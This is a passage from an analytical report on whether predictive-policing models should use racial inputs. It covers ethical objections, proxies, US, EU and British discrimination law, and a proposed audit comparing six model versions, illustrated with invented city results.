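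This is a good reason to check for such errors, but it doesn't justify including race everywhere. In the Communities and Crime data, Wilkinson and Čevora's race-blind model overestimated violence only slightly in the communities with the largest shares of Black residents. The argument also depends on accurate records. If police recorded fewer of the burglaries in Black tracts, the lower figure of two would be wrong, and the model with race would learn that error.

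### The case for leaving race out

Many objections to racial inputs come down to the unfairness of policing people according to who lives near them.

1. A racial input can raise the forecast for one tract above the forecast for another that is otherwise identical, and so bring it more patrols.
2. Patrols are a burden, because they make stops and searches more likely.
3. The state should not burden people because of their neighbours' race.

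For example, in the invented city used earlier to explain feature removal, the full model predicts 140 crimes in a mostly Black tract and 120 in an equally disadvantaged, mostly white tract.

A defender of racial inputs can reply that patrols are not always a burden. ResourceRouter gives officers a 15-minute timer for each visit, then blocks the square for a while so that they go elsewhere. An officer parked outside a petrol station for 15 minutes burdens hardly anyone. But if patrols are a benefit, people in the mostly white tract can then complain that the department is giving them less protection because of their neighbours' race.

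A better reply is that residents have no control over their neighbours' burglaries either, yet few people object when police patrol a street because of recent break-ins. Every place-based forecast treats people according to what is around them. I think most critics would say that patrols exist to prevent burglaries, so a recent burglary is a reason to patrol in a way that the residents' race is not. Kennedy accepted that racial suspicion might sometimes be statistically reasonable but still opposed it, calling it a racial tax on innocent Black people. He thought everyone should share the burden of policing without it. That burden is small if removing race from a model reduces its accuracy only slightly.

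A separate objection, based on criminology, is that police should act on the causes of crime. If Sampson and Wilson are right, race is a marker for those causes and not itself a cause, so on this view a developer should measure deprivation directly and leave race out.

A rule that crime-prediction models may use only causes of crime would be far too strict, because an input can help predict crime without causing it, just as a barometer predicts rain. Einarsson and colleagues mention that distance to railway bridges predicts crime in some places and that places of worship are a powerful predictor in others. Nobody supposes that places of worship cause crime, and nobody has campaigned to remove them from the models.

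This reply does not answer a more modest version of the objection. Markers are less dependable than causes, because their relationship with crime can change from one city to another, as Vélez and others found for percent Black. They are also less useful for deciding how to respond. If a forecast is high because of vacant houses, a city can board them up, but if it is high because of percent Black, the city has no guidance except to send more police. These are reasons to look for better measures of deprivation and to distrust percent Black until someone finds them, but not to think that using it is always wrong.

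The last objection is about stigma. A government that uses data on Black residents to predict crime appears to endorse the belief that Black people are dangerous, which does harm even if the forecast is accurate. The philosopher Mathias Risse and the economist Richard Zeckhauser replied to a similar argument about police stops in 2004. They thought that most of the harm people attribute to racial profiling comes from the racism and police abuse that surround it, so ending the practice would remove only a small part of that harm. Their reply has some force here too, because residents don't see a model's inputs, and a race-blind model that sent as many patrol cars would look the same to them.

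Still, even a small harm justifies removing an input that does little good. Yang and Dobbie report that researchers who built a tool to predict violence by psychiatric patients left race out to avoid any appearance of racial profiling, and found that accuracy barely changed. The Dutch data scientist who created CAS gave a similar reason for leaving out ethnicity. A department could avoid the stigma by keeping its inputs secret, but then nobody outside could check the model.

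### Whether the objections reach proxies

Someone who accepts one of these objections may have to give up more than percent Black. How much more depends on the objection.

In the invented city, the race-blind model predicts slightly more crime in the two poor tracts than the constant-race model does, because disadvantage partly stands in for race. So race still affects the forecasts, but the two tracts get the same forecast. Nobody in the mostly Black tract can point to an equally poor white tract that gets fewer patrols. Residents of poor tracts can still complain as a group, whatever their race, that other people's race has raised their forecasts. That complaint seems weaker to me, but it still has some force because most of the people affected are Black.

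The objection to markers, which predict crime without contributing to it, applies to a different set of proxies. It applies to a cell's east–west position, which predicts crime only because of what is there, but not to poverty or vacant housing if these contribute to crime. Stigma is a reason to remove the "Asian Heritage" category from Durham's custody tool, but it gives little reason to remove distance to a motorway as an input.

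None of the three objections supports removing everything correlated with race, which would leave most models with no inputs. A developer who removes the percentage of Black residents but keeps the poverty rate may therefore be consistent, because she may object to stigma or to unequal treatment of equally poor places.

### Which inputs people consider fair

Few surveys have asked people about racial inputs to patrol forecasts, but some have asked about inputs to other models. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about a tool that predicts reoffending. They asked whether each input was fair to use and about eight of its properties, such as its relevance, its reliability and whether people had any choice about it. They could use the answers about properties to predict with more than 85% accuracy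 whether a person would call an input fair. Percent Black would probably do badly by these standards, since nobody chooses their neighbours' race and many people would doubt its relevance.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) showed 18 people with no AI training a model that rates borrowers as good or bad credit risks. They explained eight common measures of fairness and helped each person turn their own ideas about fairness into criteria a computer could check. The participants wrote 47 criteria. Thirty-two went beyond applying one of the standard measures, and 18 were about how the model used its inputs rather than about its results.

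Nine of the 18 participants wanted to keep certain inputs out of the model. Eight would accept some inputs in training if they had little or no influence on the predictions. One participant saw no reason to collect data on gender or foreign workers, except perhaps for statistics. Another thought the developer should give the model data on gender, but that gender should not contribute to the predictions.

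The second wish, that race not contribute to the prediction, can mean two things, and the difference matters for crime models. Setting the weight on race to zero during training is the same as deleting race, whereas training with race and then holding it constant removes the proxy effects. The study's software defined "does not contribute" as a weight of zero, so the study could not show which method these people would prefer if someone explained the difference.

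Participants also objected to inputs that are not legally protected characteristics. Of the 15 criteria that used a standard measure of fairness, only two concerned age or gender, and others concerned attributes such as the borrower's type of job. Several people wanted to exclude whether an applicant had a telephone because they thought it irrelevant. A developer who removes only race may therefore fail to satisfy the people affected.

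This is weak evidence about policing. Luo and colleagues recruited through one university, the credit data did not include race, and a borrower's stake in a loan differs from a resident's stake in a patrol. The residents whose views matter most live in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, and they might want more protection, fewer stops or both.

### Racial classifications in United States law

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution requires state and local governments, including city police, to give everyone equal protection of the laws. If a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The standard is the same whether the government meant to help or harm a racial group, and governments usually lose.

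In 1944, in an early case about predicted danger, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, reasoning that the army could not quickly separate the disloyal from the loyal. The Court repudiated that decision in 2018.

It is unclear whether using the percentage of Black residents in a census tract counts as a racial classification. In 2020 Yang and Dobbie knew of no precedent that applied the rules on racial classifications to predictive algorithms, and no court appears to have settled the question for place-based models since. A police department could argue that the model classifies places, not people, because everyone in a tract gets the same forecast regardless of race.

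Some court decisions about schools support the department. In 2007 Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that officials could consider the racial make-up of neighbourhoods when choosing sites for new schools, and that strict scrutiny would probably not apply because no pupil would be treated differently because of their own race. In 2009 a California appeals court upheld Berkeley's system for assigning pupils to schools, which scored small areas partly by their share of pupils of colour. But the California court was applying state law, and Berkeley was trying to integrate its schools. A court might be less willing to allow the use of an area's racial make-up to predict crime.

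Other law treats decisions about areas as decisions about race. Courts apply strict scrutiny to an electoral district if race was the predominant reason for its boundaries, even though the district includes all residents, whatever their race. American lending law has long restricted redlining, in which banks avoid neighbourhoods because of who lives there. The comparison with electoral districts gives critics only limited support, since percent Black is rarely the predominant input in a model with dozens of others.

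If strict scrutiny did apply, a police department would struggle to satisfy it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court named only two interests outside university admissions that had justified official use of race: remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. Some scholars argue that accurate prediction is itself a compelling interest. Even if courts accepted that, the department would also have to show that it needed race to forecast crime, which becomes harder with each result showing that race-blind models do about as well.

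#### Why proxies face an easier test

A race-blind model is much safer in court, even if its proxies reproduce most of the racial pattern. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a policy does not violate the Equal Protection Clause merely because it affects racial groups unequally. A challenger must prove that the government intended to discriminate. A developer who includes the poverty rate because it predicts crime has no such intention. A developer who chose it as a substitute for race might, but this would be hard to prove.

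Yang and Dobbie think it makes no sense to bar race but allow its proxies. If percent Black is objectionable because it makes predictions depend on race, then so is a poverty rate whose weight includes part of race's effect. A consistent rule would bar every input correlated with race, which in their data on New York City defendants meant all of the commonly used inputs, including the current charge.

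They also found that developers follow no clear principle when choosing which inputs to exclude. All eight of the criminal-justice tools they surveyed, including PredPol and COMPAS, left out race, but only three also left out at least some likely proxies for it. The US Parole Commission dropped education and employment from its risk score because they were heavily correlated with race, but kept prior convictions, which are also correlated with race.

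The charge of incoherence is persuasive if the law is meant to stop race from affecting predictions, but less so if it is meant to stop governments from sorting people by race. A judge could consistently think that official racial categories are divisive in themselves and accept that other categories will sometimes produce similar results. But anyone who holds this position should not claim that a race-blind model is free of racial influence.

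### The retreat from disparate-impact rules

Federal regulations used to offer another way to challenge race-blind models. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, as many police departments do. From 1966 the Justice Department's regulations also imposed what lawyers call disparate-impact liability, banning methods that had a discriminatory effect, whatever the intention.

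The Department of Justice (2025) deleted those provisions on 10 December 2025, after an executive order in April directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The department will no longer pursue funding recipients under Title VI for unintended effects. The U.S. Department of Transportation made the same change to its rules in 2026.

This changed less for residents who might want to sue, because the Supreme Court had already decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not enforce the regulations in court. Only the federal government could use them against a police department. Some state laws go further. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for instance, lets people sue state and local government bodies over methods that have a discriminatory effect, and Chicago's police belong to such a body.

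The Department of Justice argued that fear of liability pushes organizations to analyse their effects on each race and then adjust the results by treating racial groups differently. The rule does not forbid the analysis, but a cautious police department might now see less reason to do one. The law firm Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that the rule is in tension with guidance Attorney General Pam Bondi issued in July 2025, which recommended that funding recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. That guidance mainly addressed diversity programmes and warned against using neutral criteria as substitutes for race. A police department following it would need racial data to find out which of its inputs were acting as substitutes.

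The legal scholars Kim and Eisler think that the law is retreating from the wrong cases, because disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits the human decision-makers for whom legislators designed it. One practical reason to agree is that an auditor can rerun a model without one input and measure the difference, but cannot run the same test on a police captain's decisions.

### Place-based systems under EU law

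The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this leaves other crime forecasting legal. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list place-based prediction as outside the ban. The law firm Freshfields adds that the ban can still apply if police use location data to profile a person. A system that predicted a man's offending solely from a profile based on his postcode could therefore be illegal, even though a map of burglary risk would be legal.

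Place-based systems also mostly fall outside the Act's next strictest category, "high-risk" systems, whose developers and users must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for consultation in May, exclude, for example, a forecast of burglary risk in a neighbourhood, provided that the system does not link the forecast to identifiable people. They also exclude systems that give neighbourhoods "criminality scores" without profiling individuals. A system that predicts who will commit the crimes in an area counts as high-risk.

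The distinction depends on what a system predicts, and it may not mean much to a resident whom officers stop because of a map. It is also less clear in practice. CAS made forecasts about 125-metre squares, so it would probably have fallen outside the high-risk category. But it used the number of known suspects living near each square, and where only one lived nearby, a higher forecast came partly from that person's record.

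A July 2026 amendment delayed the start of the duties for high-risk police systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay makes little difference for a purely place-based system, because most of those duties would not have applied to it.

#### An area's ethnic make-up as a criterion

EU discrimination law has come closer than American law to settling whether an area's ethnic make-up can stand in for its residents' ethnicity. A Danish law requires towns to reduce public family housing in deprived areas, but only those where more than half of the residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or those immigrants' descendants. Tenants who faced losing their homes went to court.

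The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the criterion might amount to direct ethnic discrimination, even though "non-Western" covers many ethnic groups, and left the decision to the Danish court (*Prohibition of discrimination*, 2025). The Danish court must decide whether the criterion is really based on the ethnic origin of most residents, and whether those residents are worse off than people in areas with similar social and economic conditions but fewer immigrants. If it finds no direct discrimination, it must still consider whether the law puts some ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

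The same comparison between equally deprived areas makes percent Black objectionable in the invented city. The ruling also makes the Dutch police's decision to drop their count of "non-Western" residents look prudent, but it is only an analogy. The directive that the court applied covers housing and some other fields, and may not cover patrols. The Danish law also used its threshold alone to select which deprived areas it would affect, whereas a count in a crime model is one input among many.

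### The equality duty in Britain

British law puts more weight on what a police force finds out before it uses a system. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Officials must properly consider a policy's effects and get the information they need to do so, but the duty does not require any particular result.

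The leading case on police technology is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. The force had used live facial recognition in Cardiff to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected that the software might make more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities.

Nobody proved that the facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, but the police force lost on this point because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out. The manufacturer cited commercial confidentiality and would not reveal what data it had used to train the software. The court said this was understandable but did not release the force from its own duty. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court said this was not enough either. The court also found that the force had given its officers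 too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that its data protection assessment was inadequate.

*Bridges* was about facial recognition, but the equality duty applies equally to crime maps. A force could not meet the duty merely by deleting ethnicity from the inputs, because it still would not know where the patrols would go. It also could not rely on a supplier's assurance that the software was unbiased. A force that investigated the effects carefully and decided to go ahead could meet the duty even if patrols remained unequal, although residents could still sue for discrimination.

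Such a claim could succeed even if the statistics were sound. British immigration officers at Prague airport had questioned Roma travellers more sceptically than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum. In 2004 the House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination even if the generalization was true. Under the Equality Act, a public body generally cannot justify direct racial discrimination by showing that it was useful. The law is as unsettled in Britain as in the United States on whether using a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up would count as direct discrimination.

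### Race in training and in audits

In all three legal systems, the riskiest way to use race is as an input when the model makes predictions. Using race only in training, or only to audit the results, raises different issues.

A developer can train a model with percent Black as an input and then hold it constant when making forecasts. Yang and Dobbie argue that American courts should not apply strict scrutiny to this method, because its purpose is to prevent race from affecting how the government treats anyone. If courts did apply strict scrutiny, Yang and Dobbie think the method would survive as a narrowly tailored correction for proxy effects and past bias.

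The fallback argument has become harder to make since 2023, because the Supreme Court accepts remedies for specific, identified violations but not for the general effects of history. The main argument is stronger but has a gap. In the invented city, holding race constant moved a tract with many bars above a poorer one. A resident of the tract with the bars could truthfully say that police would not be there if the developer had ignored race. No court seems to have decided whether that amounts to treating anyone differently because of race.

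Auditing is easier to defend, because measuring how patrols affect different groups does not itself determine where officers go. American courts have relied on such measurements. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge found the city's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional, partly because an analysis showed that police made more stops in areas with more Black and Hispanic residents, even after accounting for crime. The legal risk begins when a department changes its patrols to achieve a racial balance. In Britain, *Bridges* makes some kind of audit nearly compulsory.

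The EU permits audits with sensitive personal data but does not require them for systems that are not high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the same amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, lets developers and users of any AI system process data such as a person's ethnic origin when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. That description fits a patrol model trained on what patrols find. Because the regulation covers correction as well as detection, it might also allow some uses of race in training.

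The conditions are strict. Other data, including anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organization must limit access to the data, share them with no one else, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed them. Police must also comply with the EU's separate directive on law-enforcement data.

A police force can often audit a crime map without the special permission, because census counts for a whole neighbourhood are not normally personal data. It can use these counts to compare the forecasts for areas with different populations. It would need the permission to use individual records of ethnicity to check whether officers in the marked squares were stopping some groups more than others.

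## How to test a model without racial inputs before police use it

Kadar and Pletikosa suggested showing how well a crime model does without race. This takes more than retraining the model once and comparing two scores, because a model can keep its accuracy by using other inputs to select the same places. A police department also needs to know which places change, who lives in them and how much racial information remains in the model.

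A fuller test would compare six versions of the model on past data. Most of its steps have published precedents, but three appear to have none and are proposals: running all six versions side by side, comparing the lists of places chosen with and without race, and setting rules for acting on the results.

### Six versions of one model

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| All inputs | Nothing |
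| No racial shares | Remove percent Black, percent Hispanic and similar columns |
| No racial data | Also remove diversity indices and the racial part of any composite |
| No strong proxies | Also remove inputs closely correlated with race |
| Crime history only | Remove everything except past crime |
| Race held constant | Train with all inputs, then give every place the city's average racial figures when forecasting |

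If a composite measure such as a disadvantage index includes percent Black, the developer should recalculate the index without it. Deleting the whole index would also remove the model's data on poverty, and nobody could tell whether a change in the results came from losing the racial data or the poverty data.

Testing a version without strong proxies shows how much accuracy the forecasts lose when those inputs are removed. The test is not a recommendation to remove them, since deleting the poverty rate, for example, may make forecasts worse for reasons unrelated to race. The developer should choose the cut-off for a strong proxy before seeing any results. Any cut-off, such as the correlation of 0.5 that Einarsson and colleagues used, will miss inputs that reveal race only in combination.

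Research on lending gives a reason to include the version that holds race constant. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes work by Hurlin and colleagues on credit scoring. Removing an input and retraining did not necessarily make the credit model fair and could greatly reduce its accuracy, partly because correlated inputs took its place. Neutralizing an input without retraining sometimes improved fairness with little loss of accuracy.

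All six versions need the same algorithm, training data and test data, but each should have its own settings, such as the number of decision trees, because settings that suit 89 inputs may not suit ten. Kadar and Pletikosa chose the settings for each set of inputs using only the training tracts.

### Accuracy and errors

The developer should report accuracy separately for each type of crime, both on a later year and on places outside the training data. When testing on unseen places, the developer should also withhold those places' past crimes from the inputs.

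The developer should report each score with a measure of its uncertainty, which can differ greatly between versions of the model. Across the five groups of test tracts in New York, the R² for total crime had a standard deviation of 0.16 for the best census-only model and 0.03 for the best model with all features. The developer should therefore also report how much the difference in score between two versions varies from group to group.

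R² measures a model's fit across the whole city, but police patrol only a few places. Hot-spot researchers often use the hit rate, the share of later crimes that fall inside the flagged area. *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) notes that flagging a larger area raises the hit rate, so two versions of a model are comparable only if they flag the same amount of land. *Public decision support for low population density areas* (2019) suggests letting the decision-maker set that amount, for example at 5% of the city.

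The next step is to break the errors down by who lives in each place. Kadar and Pletikosa mapped their models' errors for grand larceny. The census model came within a factor of about 1.6 of the true count in 1,652 of 2,154 tracts, and the full model did so in 1,850. They described the improvement by borough and by land use, such as parks and the airport. The same map could have shown whether the remaining errors were concentrated in Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods.

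Jiang and colleagues recommend that every crime-prediction system report overestimates and underestimates by ethnic group, and that police check for missing records before using a system. They weight each error by the residents it affects, so they do not need to assign each neighbourhood to a single group. Such labels can be crude, since in the Baltimore simulation Semsar and colleagues would have classed a neighbourhood with 21 Black, 20 White and ten Latino residents as Black.

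Some difference in errors between groups will arise by chance. Atif and Giudici test for this by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data show as large a difference as the real data. Using race only for the audit, they tested four kinds of mortgage model and found that errors differed between groups in all four. A crime model needs a modified test, because neighbouring places tend to have similar residents and similar errors. Shuffling individual tracts would destroy that pattern and make chance differences look significant, so an auditor should shuffle larger districts instead.

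### Which places change

The predictive accuracy index, a measure designed for patrols, can stay the same even when a change to the model sends police to different places. The index divides the hit rate by the percentage of the city that a model flags. In an invented example from *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (2020), a model finds three hot spots that cover 3% of a city and contain 27% of its crime, so it scores 9. A model that flagged a different 3% with just as much crime would also score 9, but officers would go to different streets.

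The overlap between two lists is the share of places that appear on both. If each version flags 100 squares and 96 are the same, the overlap is 96%. If the two versions are equally accurate, an overlap of 96% means that removing race would barely change patrols. With an overlap of 60%, the lists send police to substantially different streets, and the department can consider fairness when choosing between them without losing accuracy.

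Many algorithms involve some randomness, so the developer should also retrain the full model several times and measure how much its list of squares changes between runs. If two runs of the full model share only 62% of their squares, a 60% overlap between the full model and the version without racial inputs is almost no evidence that removing those inputs changed the list.

Overlap will often be high because the places with the most crime tend to stay the same. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) measures this persistence with an entropy score, which is low when a model keeps choosing the same places. A model that divided its choices evenly among four squares would score 2, and an even split among 64 would score 6. More accurate models had lower entropy. Even a model with relatively high entropy made 43.6% of its selections in locations that stayed hot for more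 than three-quarters of the study period.

Comparing entropy cannot replace measuring overlap, because two versions could choose entirely different squares and still have the same score. But it does give a reason to look closely at the squares that appear on only one list, and the developer should report how many crimes occurred in them and who lives there.

Finally, the developer should calculate how many patrols per resident each racial group would receive, as Mohler and colleagues did in Indianapolis, and compare this with the crime in that group's neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues divide a neighbourhood's share of police by its share of crime, so a neighbourhood with 3% of the officers and 2% of the crime scores 1.5. They found no correlation between a model's accuracy and its racial fairness, so the developer should report both.

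### Predicting race from the remaining inputs

Testers can directly measure how much racial information a model's inputs still contain by training a second model to predict race from them. A recent study of prosecutors in California shows how this can work.

A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report that omits race, people's names and skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they built that uses language models to remove these details, as well as locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour. Prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

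The researchers first checked the reports edited by bc2 and found that only 3.3% still contained something the law requires to be removed. They then used 1,445 reports, each of which named one arrestee and recorded that person's race, to test whether a reader could still guess the arrestee's race.

A language model scored how strongly each kind of clue, such as names, neighbourhoods, clothing or vehicles, suggested that the person was not white. The researchers used a regression to predict from these scores whether the person was non-white, testing it on each report after training it on all the others. They then repeated this with fewer kinds of clue. They calculated AUC within each county and averaged the results, because a prosecutor already knows which county a case comes from.

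| Clues available | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| What the law leaves in | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| What bc2 leaves in | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Little more than the county's population and the alleged offence | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

A prosecutor's office could therefore follow the California law exactly and still leave many clues to race. Walia and colleagues report that the additional deletions removed 43.1% of the remaining signal. This matches the fall from 0.702 to 0.627 if the signal is the amount above the 0.529 in the last row. Deleting percent Black from a crime model likewise satisfies a rule without necessarily achieving its purpose.

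The study probably makes the editing look somewhat better than it is, because Walia and colleagues simulated it by dropping the scores for each kind of clue, which assumes that the software never misses one. They also tried a more flexible model that used a numerical summary of the whole unedited text. It scored only 0.673, even though the text still contained names and sometimes stated race, and they concluded that it had too few reports to learn from. So a low score can mean that the second model is weak, and a city with 150 tracts would have about a tenth as many cases as the study had. An auditor should try several algorithms and report the highest score.

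Walia and colleagues suggest that California also require the removal of locations. A crime-mapping model can't drop them, because it forecasts where crime will happen. In a segregated city, almost any useful set of inputs will predict race fairly well, so a high score is not a reason to reject a model, though it does show that the inputs contain racial information. The auditor should also measure how closely the forecasts follow racial make-up, to see how much of that information reaches them.

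#### Why a low score is not enough

The idea of testing fairness by predicting race goes back at least to *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). The paper starts from a US employment guideline that treats it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Decisions that fail this standard can predict group membership better than chance. The paper measures how well they do so with the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two groups' error rates and is 50% for pure guessing.

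However, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that decisions can be extremely unequal even when the balanced error rate is close to 50%. This can happen with patrol software because it selects so few places. Suppose a city has 500 squares where most residents are Black and 500 where most are white, and the software flags ten squares, all in the first group. An auditor who guesses "mostly Black" for flagged squares and "mostly white" for the rest is wrong about 490 of the mostly Black squares and none of the others. The balanced error rate is 49%, barely better than tossing a coin, yet every patrol goes to a mostly Black area. The test must therefore count patrols as well.

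### What the results would justify

The results below are invented. The city of Ashby has 2,000 squares, and each version of the model flags 100 of them for burglary patrols. The last column shows how well the inputs that still vary between squares predict whether most of a square's residents are Black, measured by AUC.

| Version | Change in R² on unseen places | Next year's burglaries in flagged squares | Overlap with full list | Patrols per Black resident ÷ per white resident | AUC for race |
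|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | – | 31% | – | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| No racial shares | −0.01 ± 0.01 | 31% | 97% | 2.4 | 0.97 |
| No racial data | −0.01 ± 0.01 | 31% | 96% | 2.3 | 0.93 |
| No strong proxies | −0.08 ± 0.02 | 30% | 90% | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| Crime history only | No forecast | 30% | 88% | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| Race held constant | −0.02 ± 0.01 | 31% | 95% | 2.2 | 0.93 |

Removing all racial data barely reduces the accuracy of Ashby's model, but it changes only four squares in 100 and leaves patrols nearly as unequal. A model that uses only crime history predicts the following year's crime almost as well, so the department might prefer this simpler model wherever it has good records.

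The next table compares Ashby with three other invented cities. Arrows run from the model with all inputs to the model without racial data. The last row compares forecasts for mostly Black areas with a survey of burglary victims, after scaling both to the same citywide total. A survey is rarely large enough to check forecasts for single squares, but it can be used to check them for groups of neighbourhoods.

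| | Ashby | Brookfield | Carrick | Dunmore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's burglaries in flagged squares | 31% → 31% | 30% → 26% | 30% → 29% | 9% → 9% |
| Overlap between the two versions | 96% | 70% | 86% | 60% |
| Overlap after retraining the same version | 97% | 96% | 95% | 62% |
| Patrols per Black resident ÷ per white resident | 2.4 → 2.3 | 2.4 → 1.7 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 2.1 → 2.1 |
| Forecast for mostly Black areas compared with survey | +1% → 0% | 0% → −15% | +40% → +32% | No survey |

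Ashby should drop the racial inputs, which do nothing useful there. The department should not tell residents that patrols have become fairer, because the patrols have hardly changed. The survey suggests that the remaining inequality largely reflects where burglaries happen.

**Brookfield should look for causes of burglary that its model leaves out.** Without race as an input, patrols are more equal, but the model underestimates burglary in mostly Black areas by 15%. Race must be a proxy for something the other inputs miss. The developer could add data on vacant houses or broken street lights to the version without race and see whether the gap closes. Until the gap closes, using that version would give burglary victims in those areas too little protection.

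**Carrick should change the outcome it measures.** Both versions predict police records well but overestimate burglary in mostly Black areas. Removing race corrects only eight of the 40 percentage points of overestimation, because the main problem is in the records. The department could train on victims' reports instead of everything officers record, or use the survey to correct the counts. It would then have to repeat the whole test, because race might matter more or less for the new outcome.

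Suppose a simple map of last year's burglaries captures 12% of burglaries. The model captures 9%, with or without race, and flagging squares at random would capture 5%. Dunmore should not deploy the model, because it does worse than the map. The low overlap between the lists produced with and without race does not show that race matters, because the list changes almost as much when the developer retrains the same version.

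Real results will rarely be this clear. The same city could show Brookfield's pattern for burglary and Carrick's for drug offences, which is one reason to report results for each crime separately.

### Objections to the test

#### Tests on past data miss feedback

In the Baltimore simulation, feedback between patrols and crime records left officers less evenly spread on day 300 than on day 1. Testing only the first day's forecasts would have missed this.

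A department can reduce this problem by running a similar simulation for each of the six versions. Semsar and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times and based their 40% reporting rate on national figures weighted by Baltimore's mix of crimes. Another city could use local reporting rates for each neighbourhood. It should also try a range of assumptions about how often patrols deter crime.

A simulation can't show what officers will do. Jiang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in Montevideo, Uruguay, in which a US-developed prediction system did not reduce crime significantly more than local analysts did. If a model passes, police should therefore try it in a limited trial first and record stops and searches as well as crimes.

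#### Small cities have too little data

Suppose a town gets the same results as Brookfield, but from only 120 burglaries. The version with race captures 36 and the version without it captures 31. If both versions capture 24 of the same burglaries, the comparison depends on the 12 that only the first captured and the seven that only the second captured. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time, so the town could not tell whether race helped. Even in New York, with over 2,000 tracts, Kadar and Pletikosa found that their models kept improving as they added data.

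Combining several years of records helps if the town has not changed much. Combining several towns gives more data but assumes that race and crime are related in the same way in each, and criminologists have found that this is often untrue. A town that can't run a meaningful test has little reason to buy a complicated model, and a map of recent burglaries may work just as well.

#### Passing may give false assurance

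The Markup reported that PredPol's maker used the absence of race data as a selling point, and a supplier could use a passed test in the same way. Publishing the full table, rather than only whether the model passed, would make this harder because residents could see that Ashby's patrols had barely changed.

Developers can also improve their results by adjusting a model until it passes. Walia and colleagues found that an early version of bc2 left some racial clue or location in 30% of reports, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. After they fixed these errors, the figure fell to 6.7%. They acknowledge that this may overstate the improvement, because they used the same reports to find the errors and to measure the result. A police department should set its pass marks in advance and keep one year of records away from the developer until the model is final.

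A passing result also becomes outdated as neighbourhoods change, police change what they record and suppliers add new inputs. The department should therefore repeat the test every year and after any major update.
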